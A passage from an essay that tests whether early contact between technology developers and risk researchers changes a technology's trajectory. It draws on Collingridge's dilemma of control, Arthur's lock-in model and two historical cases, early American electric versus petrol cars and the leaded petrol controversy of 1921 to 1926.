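# Whether early contact between technology developers and risk researchers changes the course of a technology

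## The claim, and how a historical case can test it

In the study of technological risk, early contact is exchange between the developers of a new technology and risk researchers before the technology is in wide use. It can be a private letter of warning, a seat on a safety committee or years of joint research. Developers are the people and organisations that design, make or sell the technology. A risk researcher is anyone who studies the harm it may do, including some people employed by the developer.

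Risk researchers often argue that they should start talking to developers early, before designs, infrastructure and commercial interests become difficult to change. Relevant cases range from the motor cars of the 1890s to artificial intelligence (AI), where people now use the argument to guide careers, funding and company policy.

The claim has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, early contact changes a technology's trajectory, meaning which of the possible sequences of designs, uses and infrastructure it follows. In the weak form, contact changes only the safeguards. Suppose a physicist warns a reactor builder about a design. The strong form holds if the builder switches to a safer type of reactor, and only the weak form holds if the builder keeps the same type and puts a thicker shell around it. The two forms are easy to confuse, but the difference matters because a safeguard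 can be well worth having even if the technology still develops in the direction the physicist feared.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made the claim about AI and several other technologies in a chapter of BBVA OpenMind's Spanish-language collection *El próximo paso* (2016). On his centre's site, the chapter's English title is *Technological Wild Cards* (2017). He wrote that the chance to avert a risk may be brief and may come in a technology's first stages, long before the technology is mature and hard to control. He wanted risk researchers to take part at the right stages, alongside scientists, company leaders, funders, regulators and the people the technology would affect. He thought that if AI that outperforms humans in all areas was plausible this century, the decades before it called for a great deal of research and planning, on the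 design of the systems and on the institutions around them.

The chapter contains both forms of the claim. Ó hÉigeartaigh praised attempts to guide the development of an emerging technology (the strong form) and to set ethical norms and safety practices (the weak form). His encouraging examples included the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed the hazards of recombinant DNA. For AI, he pointed to recent conferences of researchers and policymakers, ethics advisory groups inside leading AI teams, and the Partnership on AI, a new association that included five leading companies. The AI examples were evidence that contact was taking place, but nobody could know in 2016 whether it would change what any company did.

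In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) leans further towards the strong form of the claim. She treats governance as the way technologies are "shaped and steered", which includes much more than regulation. She thinks scientists and people who study existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) should work together on the culture of research: who enters a field, how they train and what responsibility they feel towards the world.

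### The dilemma of control

The case for going early usually starts from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, and his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, he argued, people could still change it, but they know too little about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, change has become slow and expensive. This is the dilemma of control. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, restates it as a conflict between knowledge and control, and fills in what happens between the two stages: groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist. (He also finds the conflict milder than Collingridge did, since a new technology often carries an old and well-understood hazard.)

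The dilemma both supports and complicates the case for early contact. Advocates rely on the point that a technology is easier to control early, which gives them their reason to hurry. But if nobody knows the technology's effects at that stage, risk researchers may have very little to tell developers.

Collingridge's own solution, which did not depend on better forecasts, was for societies to prefer technologies whose faults they can find quickly and correct cheaply. He based this on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that error is unavoidable. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), set out what this involves. Decision-makers should keep several technical options open and consider the control cost of each, which is the cost of applying a remedy if the choice turns out to be a mistake. Where nobody can estimate that cost, they should favour low fixed costs,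 so that there is less to write off. Many small units are safer in this respect than a few huge ones. Collingridge's warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he found them in nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Avoiding them means losing economies of scale.

He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Energy planners expect demand to grow, so they build generous supply just in case. Consumers adjust to the supply and use more. The growth then seems to confirm the forecast, and the planners go on building the same kind of plant.

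This changes what developers and risk researchers could usefully discuss early on. A researcher who cannot predict what harm a design will do can still ask how long it would take to withdraw it, what that would cost and who would oppose it.

Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation, a field that tries to bring public concerns into research at an early stage, often cite Collingridge's dilemma but engage much less with his remedy or its politics. They worry that the field will end up discussing how to follow a path that powerful interests have already chosen, instead of which path to choose. That would reduce the strong form of the claim to the weak one. Collingridge argues that competition also narrows the choice, because rivals who all imagine the same future compete to perfect one trajectory and stop exploring others. A developer in that position might accept many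 safeguards and still refuse to consider a change of direction.

Genus and Stirling point out problems with Collingridge's remedy. Small, correctable steps are poorly suited to a problem like climate change, which seems to need fast, large-scale change. Collingridge also did not explain how to decide who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people would get real influence over it.

He was also suspicious of experts, who in his view tend to be overoptimistic and too technical, and serve the narrow needs of the governments and large organisations that commission their work. Genus and Stirling list some of the conditions behind this: funding for expertise favours some interests over others, official secrecy protects key facts from criticism, and a few people can dominate a field. They call the last of these the "Kehoe problem", after the leading scientific authority on environmental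 lead in the 1930s, whose findings set an incorrect threshold for safe exposure.

Early contact creates a risk of capture, which occurs when an industry's interests influence what the researchers or regulators who study it ask, find or leave unsaid. When a researcher meets a developer to warn them about a risk, the developer can use the same meeting to reassure the researcher or offer a grant. Silence is the hardest form of capture to detect, because a researcher who has stopped asking a question publishes no paper on it that others could examine.

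### Path dependence and lock-in

Collingridge spoke of technologies becoming entrenched. Economists explain more exactly how that can happen, using the terms path dependence and lock-in. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on early and sometimes small events. Lock-in means that switching to an alternative has become too costly for almost anyone to attempt.

W. Brian Arthur published the best-known model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), after setting out an early version in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). The paper went through 14 rewrites in the six years between the two versions, according to IIASA, the Austrian institute that issued the early one.

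In the model, two new technologies compete to replace an outdated one. Buyers arrive one at a time and must choose immediately because their old equipment has worn out. Half of them lean towards technology A and half towards B, and each technology improves as more people adopt it. An outside observer knows all of this but not the order in which the buyers will arrive. That order represents what Arthur calls small events, circumstances too minor for any theory to include.

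Suppose half of the buyers value technology A at 10 and technology B at 8, the other half value B at 10 and A at 8, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone buys the technology they prefer, so A's lead over B rises and falls at random, as if each purchase were decided by a coin toss. If A happens to get 21 buyers ahead, the lead is worth 2.1, which is more than the 2 points by which some buyers prefer B. From then on everyone buys A, and its lead can only grow. The same would happen with B if it got 21 buyers ahead. On average, it takes 441 buyers (the square of 21) for one technology to get that far ahead.

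A government that wants B to win could subsidise it by 3. Buyers who lean towards B then start from 13 for B against 8 for A, so they choose B until A's lead passes 50. Buyers who lean towards A start from 11 for B against 10 for A, so they also choose B if A's lead is under 10. Above 50, everyone chooses A. Between 10 and 50, buyers again divide by taste and chance decides which technology wins, with even odds at a lead of 30.

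| A's lead when the subsidy of 3 for B begins | Who buys B |
|---|---|
| Under 10 | Everyone |
| Between 10 and 50 | Only buyers who lean towards B |
| Over 50 | No one |

A subsidy for B can be temporary if it starts while A's lead is under 10. After at most thirty more buyers, B is more than 20 ahead and keeps the market without the subsidy. Arthur concluded that if governments act late, a small subsidy will not bring back a technology that the market has shut out, while a large one will shift the whole market and drive out the leader.

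This is the best argument for early contact. In the model, whether contact is early depends on how far ahead the leading design is, not on how much time has passed, and a fast-selling technology can go through its 441 buyers in a week.

The mechanism does not favour the better technology. If every buyer initially values A at 10 and B at 8, and each sale of A adds 0.1 to its value while each sale of B adds 0.2, everyone buys A. After a hundred sales, A is worth 20 to the next buyer, whereas B would have been worth 28 if those hundred people had bought it instead.

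The model also implies that early contact should matter less for technologies that get more expensive as they spread, as hydroelectric power does when the good dam sites run out. A technology that takes the lead then becomes less attractive to the next buyers, so the market settles near an even split whatever order the buyers come in. A warning that swayed the first few buyers would, like any other small event, have no lasting effect. The strong form of the claim therefore needs something like increasing returns, which railways had. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* explains that a track gauge is worth more to a railway the more connecting lines use it.

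Arthur deliberately kept his model simple. Nobody in it owns a technology, sets its price or campaigns for it, and buyers do not try to guess which technology will win. Real developers do all of these things. Arthur showed in the 1989 paper that expecting one technology to prevail can help it prevail. But if the benefits of adoption level off, both technologies can survive.

Sceptics use "lock-in" more strictly. In FindLaw's entry, the term applies only when people are stuck with something inferior even though they know of a better alternative and switching would not cost much. That is a reasonable test for economists who want to know whether markets fail, but it is too narrow for a study of risk, because people can know about a safer design and still be stuck with a riskier one if switching is too expensive.

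### Four questions for each case

Collingridge and Arthur explain why early contact could matter. Whether it has mattered is a question for history, and each historical case has to answer four questions:

1. Was there contact?
2. Was the risk knowable?
3. Did a decision change because of the contact?
4. Did the change last?

A historical case must identify who spoke to whom, when they spoke, and how far the technology had spread by then. A memo from a company's own scientist to its managers counts as contact, but a published warning that no developer read does not.

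A risk was knowable if a competent person could have discovered it with the methods available at the time, though hindsight makes this hard to judge fairly. In his chapter for BBVA OpenMind, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it would have been mad to try to predict every effect of the internet before 1960, but that people could have thought about what a sophisticated worldwide communications network might bring. He also expected risk researchers to be wrong much of the time and told them to be ready for false alarms. If nobody could have known of a risk, the developer's failure to act on it doesn't count against contact, but such cases are a reason to expect less from contact when risks are similarly hard to foresee.

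The question about cause is the difficult one, because answering it requires knowing what would have happened had the contact been different. A developer who changes course after a warning may have done so because of a lawsuit, a new law, the price of materials or a rival's better product. Arthur's model illustrates how badly the sequence of events can mislead. If a lobbying campaign gives A ten buyers before anyone else arrives in the market with the 21-buyer threshold, A's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 74 per cent. That is a large effect, yet a historian who credited the campaign with every win that followed it would be wrong about two thirds of the time, because A would have won those markets anyway.

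How much one event can matter also depends on the kind of market. Arthur cites Friedrich Engels's 1894 remark that, without Napoleon, somebody else would have filled his place. That more or less holds for technologies with diminishing returns, where the outcome would have been the same anyway. With increasing returns, small events can decide the outcome, and when they do, it is a mistake to say the winner won because it was better. Arthur's example is the motor car, where petrol beat steam and steam never received the development that might have made it as good.

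Since nobody can run history twice, evidence about what would have happened without the contact has to be indirect. Useful sources include drafts and minutes from before and after a meeting, and the record of a rival firm or another country that faced the same choice without the same advice. It also matters whether someone else was about to give the same warning. Contact may also change the technology's course for the worse, since it can bring a developer ideas, staff or respectability that hasten what the researchers feared.

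Collingridge's remedy can make a change less likely to last, because a decision that is easy to correct is also easy to reverse when money runs short or managers move on. In Arthur's model, a change sustains itself only after the market has tipped, and until then someone has to keep supporting it.

The famous cases are also a biased sample. After a disaster, investigators search the archives and find the warnings that a company ignored, so ignored warnings that came true are well documented. The other famous cases are a few celebrated successes, such as Asilomar, which people have invoked as a model for nanotechnology, geoengineering and AI. Sundaram takes its standing as a paragon as a sign of how poorly anyone understands what good self-governance is. Much less evidence survives of false alarms, or of designs that an engineer dropped after a colleague's remark, because they hurt no one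 and so nobody held an inquiry. Arthur expects the past to hold a "fossil record" of rejected technologies, some potentially as good as the winners, but the surviving traces are poor evidence of what those technologies could have become.

Collingridge's dilemma may partly reflect the same bias. Parson notes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that Collingridge based it mainly on nuclear power, the major sources of air and water pollution, and the history of the car. In the decades that followed, governments brought many risks under control. We therefore can't use a list of well-known episodes to estimate how likely a given conversation is to matter. But a single well-documented case is enough to prove that contact can redirect a technology, provided the evidence shows that the technology would have developed differently without it.

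## Electric, steam and petrol cars in the United States, 1895 to 1942

Arthur gave the motor car as his example of a market that could have tipped another way, and the American market of 1900 fits that description well. The US Census Bureau counted motor vehicles for the first time that year. Its figures, reproduced in *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014), show that 109 manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 petrol cars, which gave petrol 22 per cent of production.

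Each kind of car had serious faults. Petrol cars were noisy and smelly, and drivers had to start them with a heavy, dangerous hand crank. A steam car could take up to twenty minutes to warm up, according to Invention & Technology's *Why Internal Combustion?*, and early models needed as much water as fuel. Electric cars were clean, quiet and easy to start, but they went only 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads and then took hours to recharge. Wealthy motorists often owned several types and picked one to suit the trip. The young industry expected all three types to last, as IEEE History Center's *The Rise and Fall of Early Electric Cars* (2025) recounts.

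The census figures, however, make electric cars look more popular than they were. Kirsch and Mom (2002) object in *Visions of Transportation* that the figures mix private cars with taxis. About 850 of the electric vehicles were cabs belonging to one firm, the Electric Vehicle Company. Without those cabs, petrol cars already outnumbered electric ones, 936 to about 725.

Petrol cars then quickly came to dominate the market. When the trade journal *Motor World* printed the census results in September 1902, it noted that they were out of date and that petrol now led. In *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car*, the economic historian Foreman-Peck counts 21,692 American cars made in 1904, all but 300 of them with petrol engines. Olds Motor Works alone made more than 5,000 cheap petrol cars that year. Ford's Model T, introduced in 1908, and the electric starter, which replaced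 the crank in the 1912 Cadillac, widened petrol's lead but came too late to explain it. Electric cars kept a small market in the cities, and Detroit Electric, their longest-lived maker, built 13,000 of them between 1907 and 1939.

### Electricity grids and the choice of engine

The usual explanation for the success of petrol cars is that they were cheaper and better. Taalbi and Nielsen, economic historians at Lund University in Sweden, tested this explanation in *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption of electric and gasoline cars* (2021), using a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models made in the United States between 1895 and 1942.

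Anthropocene's *Q* (2021) matched the specifications of each car model with local market conditions, including roads, petrol supply and electricity generation. It then estimated statistical models of how car makers chose an engine. Such models show how much more likely a maker was to build electric cars where, for example, electricity was plentiful, if other conditions were the same.

In the census of 1900 the average electric car was worth $1,822 and the average petrol car $938. Taalbi and Nielsen found that such gaps arose mostly because electric car makers aimed at rich customers and built expensive models. Once they compared cars of similar performance, the prices were about equal. Range was similar too, and it grew at about the same rate for both types from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. By the 1910s an electric car averaged about 90 miles on a charge, the two researchers write in Scientific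 American's *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*. (Equal range was still worth less to the driver of an electric car, who had to wait hours for the next 90 miles.)

Electricity supply made more of a difference. Makers of electric cars tended to work in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. They also did best in cities with many paved roads, because heavy batteries made their cars awkward on rough country roads. Petrol cars didn't need a grid, and shops across the country already sold petrol, along with kerosene for lamps.

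The grid spread in later decades, but car makers did not return to electric motors. Taalbi and Nielsen conclude that the industry was essentially locked in by the 1910s. Private utilities had found households unprofitable, and there was no broad political commitment to supply everyone until Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal in the 1930s, when the Rural Electrification Act provided federal loans to help do so.

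Taalbi and Nielsen reran their models with different electricity figures to see what an earlier grid would have done. In one run the country had by 1902 the electrification it actually reached in 1917, and in the other it had the electrification of 1922. Either change was enough to tip the balance towards electric cars, above all in metropolitan areas. They think the most plausible result would have been a dual system, with electric cars in the cities and petrol cars for touring and the countryside.

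Figures for the size of the effect differ between accounts of the study. The economic historian Bakker (2021) gives the clearest ones in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary in the same issue of the journal, and ties them to the twenty-year run. Taalbi gave others in an interview for RNZ's *How the electric car almost became the norm* (2025).

| Simulated or estimated result | Scenario | Account |
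|---|---|---|
| Electric cars take 68 to 79% of the market | Grid 20 years earlier | Bakker |
| 60% less carbon dioxide per car | Grid 20 years earlier | Bakker |
| Up to 75% less carbon dioxide per mile in 1940 | A dual or fully electric system, with no date given for the grid | Scientific American |
| Almost all makers choose electric, especially in large cities | Grid 15 years earlier | RNZ |
| Tens of millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide saved in the 1920s | Not specified | RNZ |

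The two percentages for carbon dioxide are compatible, because the 75 per cent is an upper limit for emissions per mile in a single year, while the 60 per cent is for emissions per car. Taalbi's remark that almost all makers would have made electric cars is harder to accept, because it exceeds the market share that Bakker reports for an even earlier grid. The remark probably holds only for the big cities.

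### What the simulation leaves open

Thomas Edison opened his first power station in New York in 1882. To give the country its 1922 grid in 1902, with electricity spreading at its historical pace, he would have had to open it in 1862, before the invention of the dynamo. A twenty-year shift is nothing like the small events in Arthur's model, such as the order in which buyers arrive. The simulation is evidence that engine choice depended on infrastructure, but it doesn't show that anyone alive in 1900 could have changed the outcome.

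The simulation also changes one thing and holds everything else fixed. A country with so much electricity so early would have had different cities, factories and railways. Petrol car makers would have faced stronger rivals and might have cut their prices or introduced the starter sooner. Electric car makers, with more customers, might have paid for better batteries. Taalbi and Nielsen estimated the simulation's relationships from the history in which petrol cars won, and nobody can check whether they would have held in the simulated one.

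Electric car makers may also have settled in well-electrified places for reasons other than the electricity supply. Foreman-Peck argues that electric cars climbed hills badly, so their makers set up on the plains, in cities such as Cleveland and Chicago. A statistical model can account for conditions its builders measured, such as paved roads, but an unmeasured condition can make electricity look more important than it was.

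Foreman-Peck rejects lock-in altogether as an explanation for the petrol car's success, because other countries reached the same result. Between 1895 and 1904, 750 car makers started up in Britain, France and Germany, and 666 of them (89 per cent) chose petrol. In the United States the share was 68 per cent. He attributes the difference to resources. The best steam cars burned a great deal of petrol to boil their water, but American petrol cost perhaps half as much as European petrol, so steam cars were easier to put up with in the United States. As motorists drove further each year, fuel costs mattered more and steam lost its appeal.

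He adds that the Locomobile, an American steam car, outsold every petrol car of its day, but this did not lock in steam. American makers had switched to petrol by 1904, well before mass production could have given petrol cars a cost advantage.

Foreman-Peck's argument depends on the countries being separate trials. He calculates that if steam had an even chance in each of four countries, it would have lost in all four only about 6 per cent of the time. But the car industry was international. The NESS blog post *Lack of Infrastructure Killed Early Electric Car* (2021) makes this objection, and some of Foreman-Peck's material supports it. The successful Pierce Arrow was a copy of a European design, and in 1905 Henry Ford was taking apart a component from a crashed French car to learn why it was so strong and light. If Americans chose petrol partly because the French had, there were fewer than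 four separate trials.

Foreman-Peck's figures also lend some support to Taalbi and Nielsen. In Germany 13 per cent of new makers chose electric cars, as did 11 per cent in the United States, but only about 6 per cent did in Britain and France. Germany had a strong electricity industry, while London in 1905 used a fifth as much power per head as Berlin. So electricity supply seems to have affected what makers built in Europe as well as in America. It is much less certain that supply could have won electric cars the whole market, since even in Germany 85 per cent of new makers chose petrol.

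### Taxi fleets, waiting buyers and oil companies

David Kirsch, a historian of technology and business at the University of Maryland, puts more weight on how people organised and imagined transport. In a lecture that the historian Julia Mansfield attended, he called it a myth that poor batteries were the main obstacle to the electric car.

His chief example is the Electric Vehicle Company, which ran from 1897 to 1912. Its owners wanted to sell rides instead of cars, as part of an all-electric city transport service on road and rail. They planned 12,000 cabs and never came close. Kirsch and Mom describe the failure as a defeat for that idea of transport as well as for the electric motor, because later motorists wanted to own and drive their vehicles. The press nicknamed the firm the "Lead Cab Trust", after its lead batteries and its finances, and Kirsch told Rhodes that its legacy hurt electric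 cars for years.

The lack of a wider grid mainly handicapped private owners who wanted to drive out of town. Cab fleets charged at their own depots, and in 1900 the electricity supply in big cities was good enough for that. If the fleets had succeeded, electric cars might have remained common in cities even without an earlier grid.

Kirsch also blames expectations. In 1901 Edison announced that he was close to a much better battery, but it did not reach the market properly until 1909, and it was not the breakthrough people had hoped for. In the meantime, Kirsch argues, many people who might have bought an electric car bought a petrol car or nothing. Arthur had shown that a technology can win because buyers expect it to. Here, high expectations of the electric car seem to have led buyers to put off buying one during the years when petrol took the lead.

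How makers later sold electric cars probably mattered less. Taalbi (2025), in *On the gendering of the early American electric car*, finds that early advertisements addressed businessmen and family men, and that makers turned to women only once sales were falling. That timing weakens historians' argument that electric cars failed partly because they gained a reputation as women's cars.

Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, focus more on why petrol stayed dominant. Earlier writers had looked for causes within the car industry, such as the fall in costs as a factory makes more cars. Cowan and Hulten point to links between industries. As Rhodes explains, drawing on the economist Richard Nelson, the spread of petrol cars made it profitable for oil companies to open filling stations along the highways, look for new oil and refine it more cheaply. This made petrol cars even more attractive.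 A rival engine therefore had to compete with the oil industry as well as with other cars.

Cowan and Hulten also consider how a market might escape lock-in, including through regulation and new scientific results. Electric car makers made late attempts to recover. In February 1914 their trade association published a standard plug so that different makes could use the same charging stations. Around the same time, Ford and Edison were working on a cheap electric car, and Ford spent $1.5 million on it before a disagreement over batteries helped to end the project. The NESS suggests that history might have changed if Ford had persisted. But the Model T was by then selling for about $600, and an electric rival would have had to overcome the petrol car's lead, which Ford had done the most to build.

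### What a risk researcher could have told a car maker

By 1900 the basic science of the greenhouse effect was in print. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius, who wanted to explain the ice ages, had published a calculation of how carbon dioxide affects the temperature of the Earth's surface. He used measurements of infrared radiation from the Moon to estimate how much heat the gas absorbs, then worked out the balance of incoming and outgoing heat for each band of latitude. He found that doubling the amount of carbon dioxide would raise temperatures by about 5 to 6°C, and that each further doubling would add roughly as much again.

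Arrhenius's colleague Arvid Högbom had estimated that the world's coal burning increased the carbon dioxide in the air by about a thousandth each year. At that rate the amount would take a thousand years to double, even if the oceans absorbed none of it. In *Worlds in the Making*, published in English in 1908, Arrhenius wrote that industry might have a noticeable effect within a few centuries. He presented this as a benefit rather than a danger, and looked forward to milder climates in the colder countries and better harvests for a growing population.

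Other scientists doubted there would be any warming. In 1900 the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström reported an experiment in which changing the amount of carbon dioxide in a tube made little difference to the heat it absorbed. He took this to mean that the air already held enough of the gas to block nearly all the heat it could. His objection persuaded many scientists for decades, but it overlooks the effect of extra carbon dioxide in the high, thin air from which heat escapes to space.

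A risk researcher who nevertheless believed Arrhenius and went to see a car maker would have had to foresee hundreds of millions of cars to make a case against petrol. The 936 petrol cars in the census would have emitted about 1,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, around a millionth of the emissions from the world's coal. This estimate assumes that each car was driven 3,000 miles a year at 17.8 miles per gallon, the average for American petrol cars in a 1902 trial. Kirsch guesses that leading engineers at the time would have given petrol no more than 2 per cent of the future market.

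Even a researcher who foresaw all this might have recommended the wrong engine. Many power stations burned coal and wasted most of its energy. Foreman-Peck cites engineers of the time who calculated that electric cars were less efficient overall than petrol cars, though better than steam cars. In the 1902 trial, steam cars travelled 8.4 miles per gallon of petrol, about half the average for cars with petrol engines. On those figures, a researcher who wanted to reduce carbon dioxide would have chosen petrol cars. Electric cars have the advantage in the estimate for 1940 partly because power stations had become far more efficient by then.

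In 1900, horses were a more immediate pollution concern than cars. New York had well over 100,000 of them, producing around a thousand tonnes of manure a day. The manure bred flies and turned to mud in wet weather and dust in dry weather. People saw the car as the solution, but electric, steam and petrol cars could all replace horses, so concern about manure gave makers a reason to build more cars without favouring any one kind.

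A risk researcher could have warned about the petrol car's more immediate hazards, such as its exhaust, its noise and the injuries from its crank, but customers already complained about these. The risk of accidents was less obvious, and insurers misjudged it in at least one case. Richard Meade, who managed a New York cab company that ran both petrol and electric cabs, wrote that every accident insurer he had spoken to thought petrol cabs more dangerous because they were faster. Yet his own accident claims were falling as he got rid of his electric cabs, which were heavy, ran on solid tyres and skidded badly.

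Collingridge's remedy would have been more useful in 1900 than any forecast. A researcher who shared his outlook could have urged makers to keep developing more than one kind of engine and to agree on a standard charging plug years before 1914, so that switching would be cheaper if petrol caused problems. But a car maker in a town without electricity could not have done much with this advice. On Taalbi and Nielsen's account, the people who decided where the grid went, rather than the car makers, had the most influence over the choice of engine.

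The history of the American car market therefore gives fair support to the idea that the technology could have developed differently, at least in cities, where electric cars were already in use. It gives almost no support to the idea that a warning about the climate could have brought this about. In 1900 the scientist best placed to give that warning thought warming would be slow and pleasant, and electric cars, though the cleaner choice, were not yet clean. By the time car makers came into contact with climate scientists, decades later, the science was much stronger, but petrol cars had filling stations, highways and an oil industry that depended on them.

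## Leaded petrol, 1921 to 1926

The car makers of 1900 had nobody to warn them about carbon dioxide, but when General Motors (GM) decided to put lead in petrol two decades later, experts on poisons began warning the company before the fuel went on sale.

On 9 December 1921, researchers at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid compound of lead, would stop a gallon of petrol from knocking. Charles Kettering ran the laboratory, and the engineer Thomas Midgley led its work on fuel.

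A petrol engine squeezes air and fuel vapour into the top of a cylinder and lights the mixture with a spark. Squeezing the mixture more tightly gets more work out of each gallon, but also makes the mixture hotter. If it gets too hot, the part that the flame has not yet reached explodes by itself. The driver hears a knock, the engine loses power, and repeated knocking can damage it. Tetraethyl lead breaks up in the hot cylinder into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chemical reactions that lead to this explosion. The fuel then burns steadily outwards from the spark, so engineers can build engines that squeeze the mixture more tightly.

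GM knew of other cures for engine knock. *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead* (Kovarik, 1994) describes the two kinds that Kettering considered. Alcohol or benzene worked when it made up 10 to 50 per cent of the fuel, while other additives worked in small doses. Iodine worked at 3 per cent and aniline at 2 per cent, but lead worked at only one part in 1,300, which cost about a penny a gallon. In 1923 Midgley calculated that GM could make three cents a gallon on a fifth of the American market, or some $36 million a year.

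Lead's one mechanical drawback was that it fouled the spark plugs. The laboratory solved this by adding a bromine compound that carried the lead out through the exhaust.

### The warnings, and a study that GM controlled

Four scientists warned Midgley and Kettering privately, as Kovarik (2005) recounts in *Ethyl*. They were Robert Wilson of MIT, Reid Hunt of Harvard, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson, and Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on tetraethyl lead for years. Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee. (He also made the first supply for Standard Oil of New Jersey, which became GM's partner in selling the fuel.)

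In October 1922 another chemist, William Mansfield Clark, warned the US Public Health Service that making the additive had already caused several serious poisonings. He also expected lead dust to hang low over busy streets. In *A 'Gift of God'?*, Rosner and Markowitz used government files to trace the response to his warning. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and that ordinary use would show whether there was a risk. The director advised the service to get its data from industry.

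In December the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, wrote to the chairman of DuPont, the chemical company that part-owned GM and would manufacture the additive. Midgley answered on 30 December that the companies had given the question "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". He still expected the average street to have too little lead to detect. Leaded petrol went on sale in Dayton 33 days later. Midgley took a long holiday in Florida at around this time to recover from lead poisoning.

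GM might have had some data by then. In March 1922 it had started asking specialists in industrial poisons to investigate. Henderson refused because he wanted more freedom and funding than "the subordinate relations which you suggest" would allow. He described the episode at a 1925 government conference, recorded in the U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question* (1925). He said that nearly everyone GM approached treated the matter as one of public safety, and that the company then dropped the matter. Ethyl, the firm that GM and Standard Oil had set up to sell the fuel, gave the lawyerly reply that it had asked the Bureau of Mines and Columbia University to do tests.

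The Bureau of Mines was a federal agency, but GM paid for its study and gained more control over it with each new contract. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its conclusions, although Kettering wanted no progress reports in the press. In June 1924 GM obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. In August Ethyl asked for the right to approve them as well, and the Bureau agreed. Bureau officials avoided the word "lead" in letters to one another in case the letters leaked. Despite this secrecy, a GM research director told the American Medical Association in July that the study would find no danger.

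The Bureau exposed monkeys, dogs, rabbits, guinea pigs and pigeons to diluted exhaust 188 times over eight months, for three or six hours at a time. It found no sign that they had stored lead. In a letter to a labour group, Henderson (1925) accepted the chemical analyses but thought the experiment was badly planned, because the Bureau had blown so much air through the chamber that dust could not build up as it does in a garage. He would have run exhaust through the room for several weeks before making the animals live in the dust.

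A later test partly supported him. The Bureau used petrol with five times the normal dose of lead and left the chamber uncleaned for six months, after which the dust on the floor was about a tenth lead. Some of the animals had stored lead too, though none looked ill.

### Deaths in the factories

The men who made the additive handled it undiluted. Pure tetraethyl lead enters the body through the skin as well as the lungs, and it attacks the brain. At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, so many men snatched at imaginary insects that workers called the plant the House of the Butterflies. Midgley later admitted that his own plant had watched for the usual signs of lead poisoning, which appeared only after a man was seriously ill.

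In September 1924 DuPont engineers visited a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, New Jersey, and found its precautions "grossly inadequate". In the last week of October, five of the 49 men there died and 35 others fell ill. At a press conference Midgley blamed careless workers, then washed his hands in the additive to show that it was safe.

Counts of the dead vary:

| Plant | Lowest count | Highest count |
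|---|---|---|
| Dayton (GM) | 2 | 2 |
| Deepwater (DuPont) | 4 | 10 |
| Bayway (Standard Oil) | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 11 | 19 |

The lowest figures come from the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, which also counted 149 poisonings. The highest are Kovarik's, but elsewhere in the same article he gives five deaths for Bayway, as newspapers did at the time. Deaths at Deepwater are hard to count because DuPont kept them out of the local paper. The *New York Times* investigated in June 1925 and found eight. Adding two at Dayton and five at Bayway gives a total of 15, which is probably close to the truth.

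New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned leaded petrol. The Bureau of Mines released its favourable findings the day after the fifth man died at Bayway. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's best-known authority on industrial lead poisoning, wrote to Cumming in February 1925 that the report had led New York State to relax its ban. The state's new rule stopped the public from buying the concentrated additive but allowed leaded petrol, which remained banned in New York City.

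Hamilton also told Cumming that workers would never trust a study that GM had paid for, especially as GM had started selling the fuel without waiting for the results.

### The conference of 20 May 1925

Cumming invited both sides to Washington. Ethyl had suspended sales two weeks earlier, after selling about 300 million gallons. After Bayway, it had already withdrawn some 17,000 hand pumps that filling stations used to add the concentrated fluid to customers' petrol, and DuPont had improved the ventilation in its plant. These changes fit the weak form of the claim for early contact because they protected workers but did not change the fuel.

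The companies argued that leaded petrol was too valuable to give up over a possible danger. Kettering said it would allow engines that went at least 50 per cent further on a gallon, at a time when many people expected American oil to run out. Frank Howard of Standard Oil called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and said that only proof of harm, not fear of it, could justify stopping.

They also had some evidence of safety. Robert Kehoe, a physiologist in Cincinnati who worked for the companies, had examined 30 men who had handled leaded petrol or breathed its exhaust, most of them for two years, and found no lead poisoning. Detroit's health department had interviewed 170 filling-station workers and also found none. Emery Hayhurst of Ohio State University reported that the cities Ohio had asked had no known cases either. He did not mention that he was a consultant to Ethyl. Rosner and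 Markowitz found this in his letters.

The critics replied that lead builds up slowly in the body and that its early effects are vague. Henderson thought that 999 ordinary doctors in a thousand would miss a mild case. He also estimated how much lead people would inhale, using existing measurements of carbon monoxide in New York's streets and roughly how much lead would accompany each litre of the gas if all the lead left the engine. He calculated that someone who spent ten hours in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram. One authority estimated that a milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning in time.

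Joseph Aub, a lead specialist at Harvard, calculated that treating all of the country's petrol would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. Hamilton granted that a company might control conditions in a factory, then asked, "But how are you going to control the whole country?"

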